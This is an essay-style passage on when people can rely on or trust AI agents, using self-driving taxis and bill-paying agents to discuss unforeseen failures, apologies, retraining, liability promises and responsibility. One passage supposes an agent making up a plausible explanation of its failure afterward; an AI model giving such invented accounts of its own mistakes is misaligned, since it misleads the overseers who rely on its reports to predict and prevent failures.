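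A mistake changes our trust in an agent much more if nobody thought that kind of mistake was possible. When a self-driving taxi scrapes a curb, the scrape counts toward the number of such mistakes its engineers allowed for. If the taxi drove a passenger to another city, they would have to admit that they didn't know the range of things it could do, and their estimates of how often it does each one would be less reliable.

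An explanation of an agent's failure should restore reliance on the agent only if it helps people predict or prevent other failures. If a company says low sun blinded its self-driving taxi's camera, engineers can rerun the scene with the sun higher and test other scenes with low sun. An explanation that the agent makes up afterward doesn't help them predict or prevent failures, however sensible it sounds.

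A friend who apologizes for revealing a secret shows that she still cares, which is evidence of the good will that Baier thinks trust depends on. But an agent's apology is mainly evidence that its training included apologies. The company's apology may be worth more, since the company can change how it tests and supervises its agents.

Repairing an agent can also weaken the evidence for relying on it. When a developer retrains a model to remove a fault, the result is a different model from the one that was tested. Some of the earlier evidence probably still applies, but the developer has to find out how much, for example by rerunning the old tests and adding new ones.

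Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, treats trustworthiness as a record of how well someone has kept a particular promise. After a breach, a customer can watch the provider more closely or find another one. Switching helps less if both services use the same underlying model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses whether someone who monitors a person past a certain point still trusts them. A babysitter, for example, might reasonably take offense at hidden cameras. If people only rely on AI agents rather than trust them, they can check every step without undermining trust.

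### Can liability justify trust?

A passenger might feel safe in the taxi because the company has to pay if the taxi hurts her. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* examines what could justify a physician's belief that a sepsis-prediction program is trustworthy. A legal duty to pay for mistakes doesn't make the program's predictions more accurate, so it can't directly justify that belief.

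A company's promise to cover its agent's mistakes can be indirect evidence that the agent is reliable. Suppose a company charges $3 each time its agent pays a bill, a mistake costs the customer $20,000, and the company promises to cover every mistake. The company will lose money if the agent makes more than one mistake in about 6,700 bills. The promise suggests that the company expects a lower rate, perhaps because of records that the customer has never seen. It is weaker evidence if the company doesn't understand its own agent, or would go bankrupt before paying.

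The promise also gives the customer a reason to use the agent even if she knows nothing about its failure rate, because she will get her money back if it fails. That reason disappears when money can't repair the damage. A pedestrian who may lose a leg needs the taxi to be safe, even if the company can pay compensation.

None of this amounts to trusting the agent. If the company is careful only because it fears lawsuits, its customers are like Potter's employees, who relied on their employer's fear of penalties. But a company, unlike a taxi, can commit to more than the law requires. Burgess's basic principle is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another, so a company can't promise what an autonomous agent will do, but it can promise to test the agent, keep and read its logs, and tell people quickly when something goes wrong. The Philadelphia police complained about a failure to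 tell people quickly.

Burgess assigns ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner, and final responsibility for choosing to use the service to the end user. The user's share seems fair if she knew how often the agent fails and accepted the risk. It seems unfair if the company did not disclose the failure rate, and it can't apply to the pedestrian, who never chose to use the taxi.
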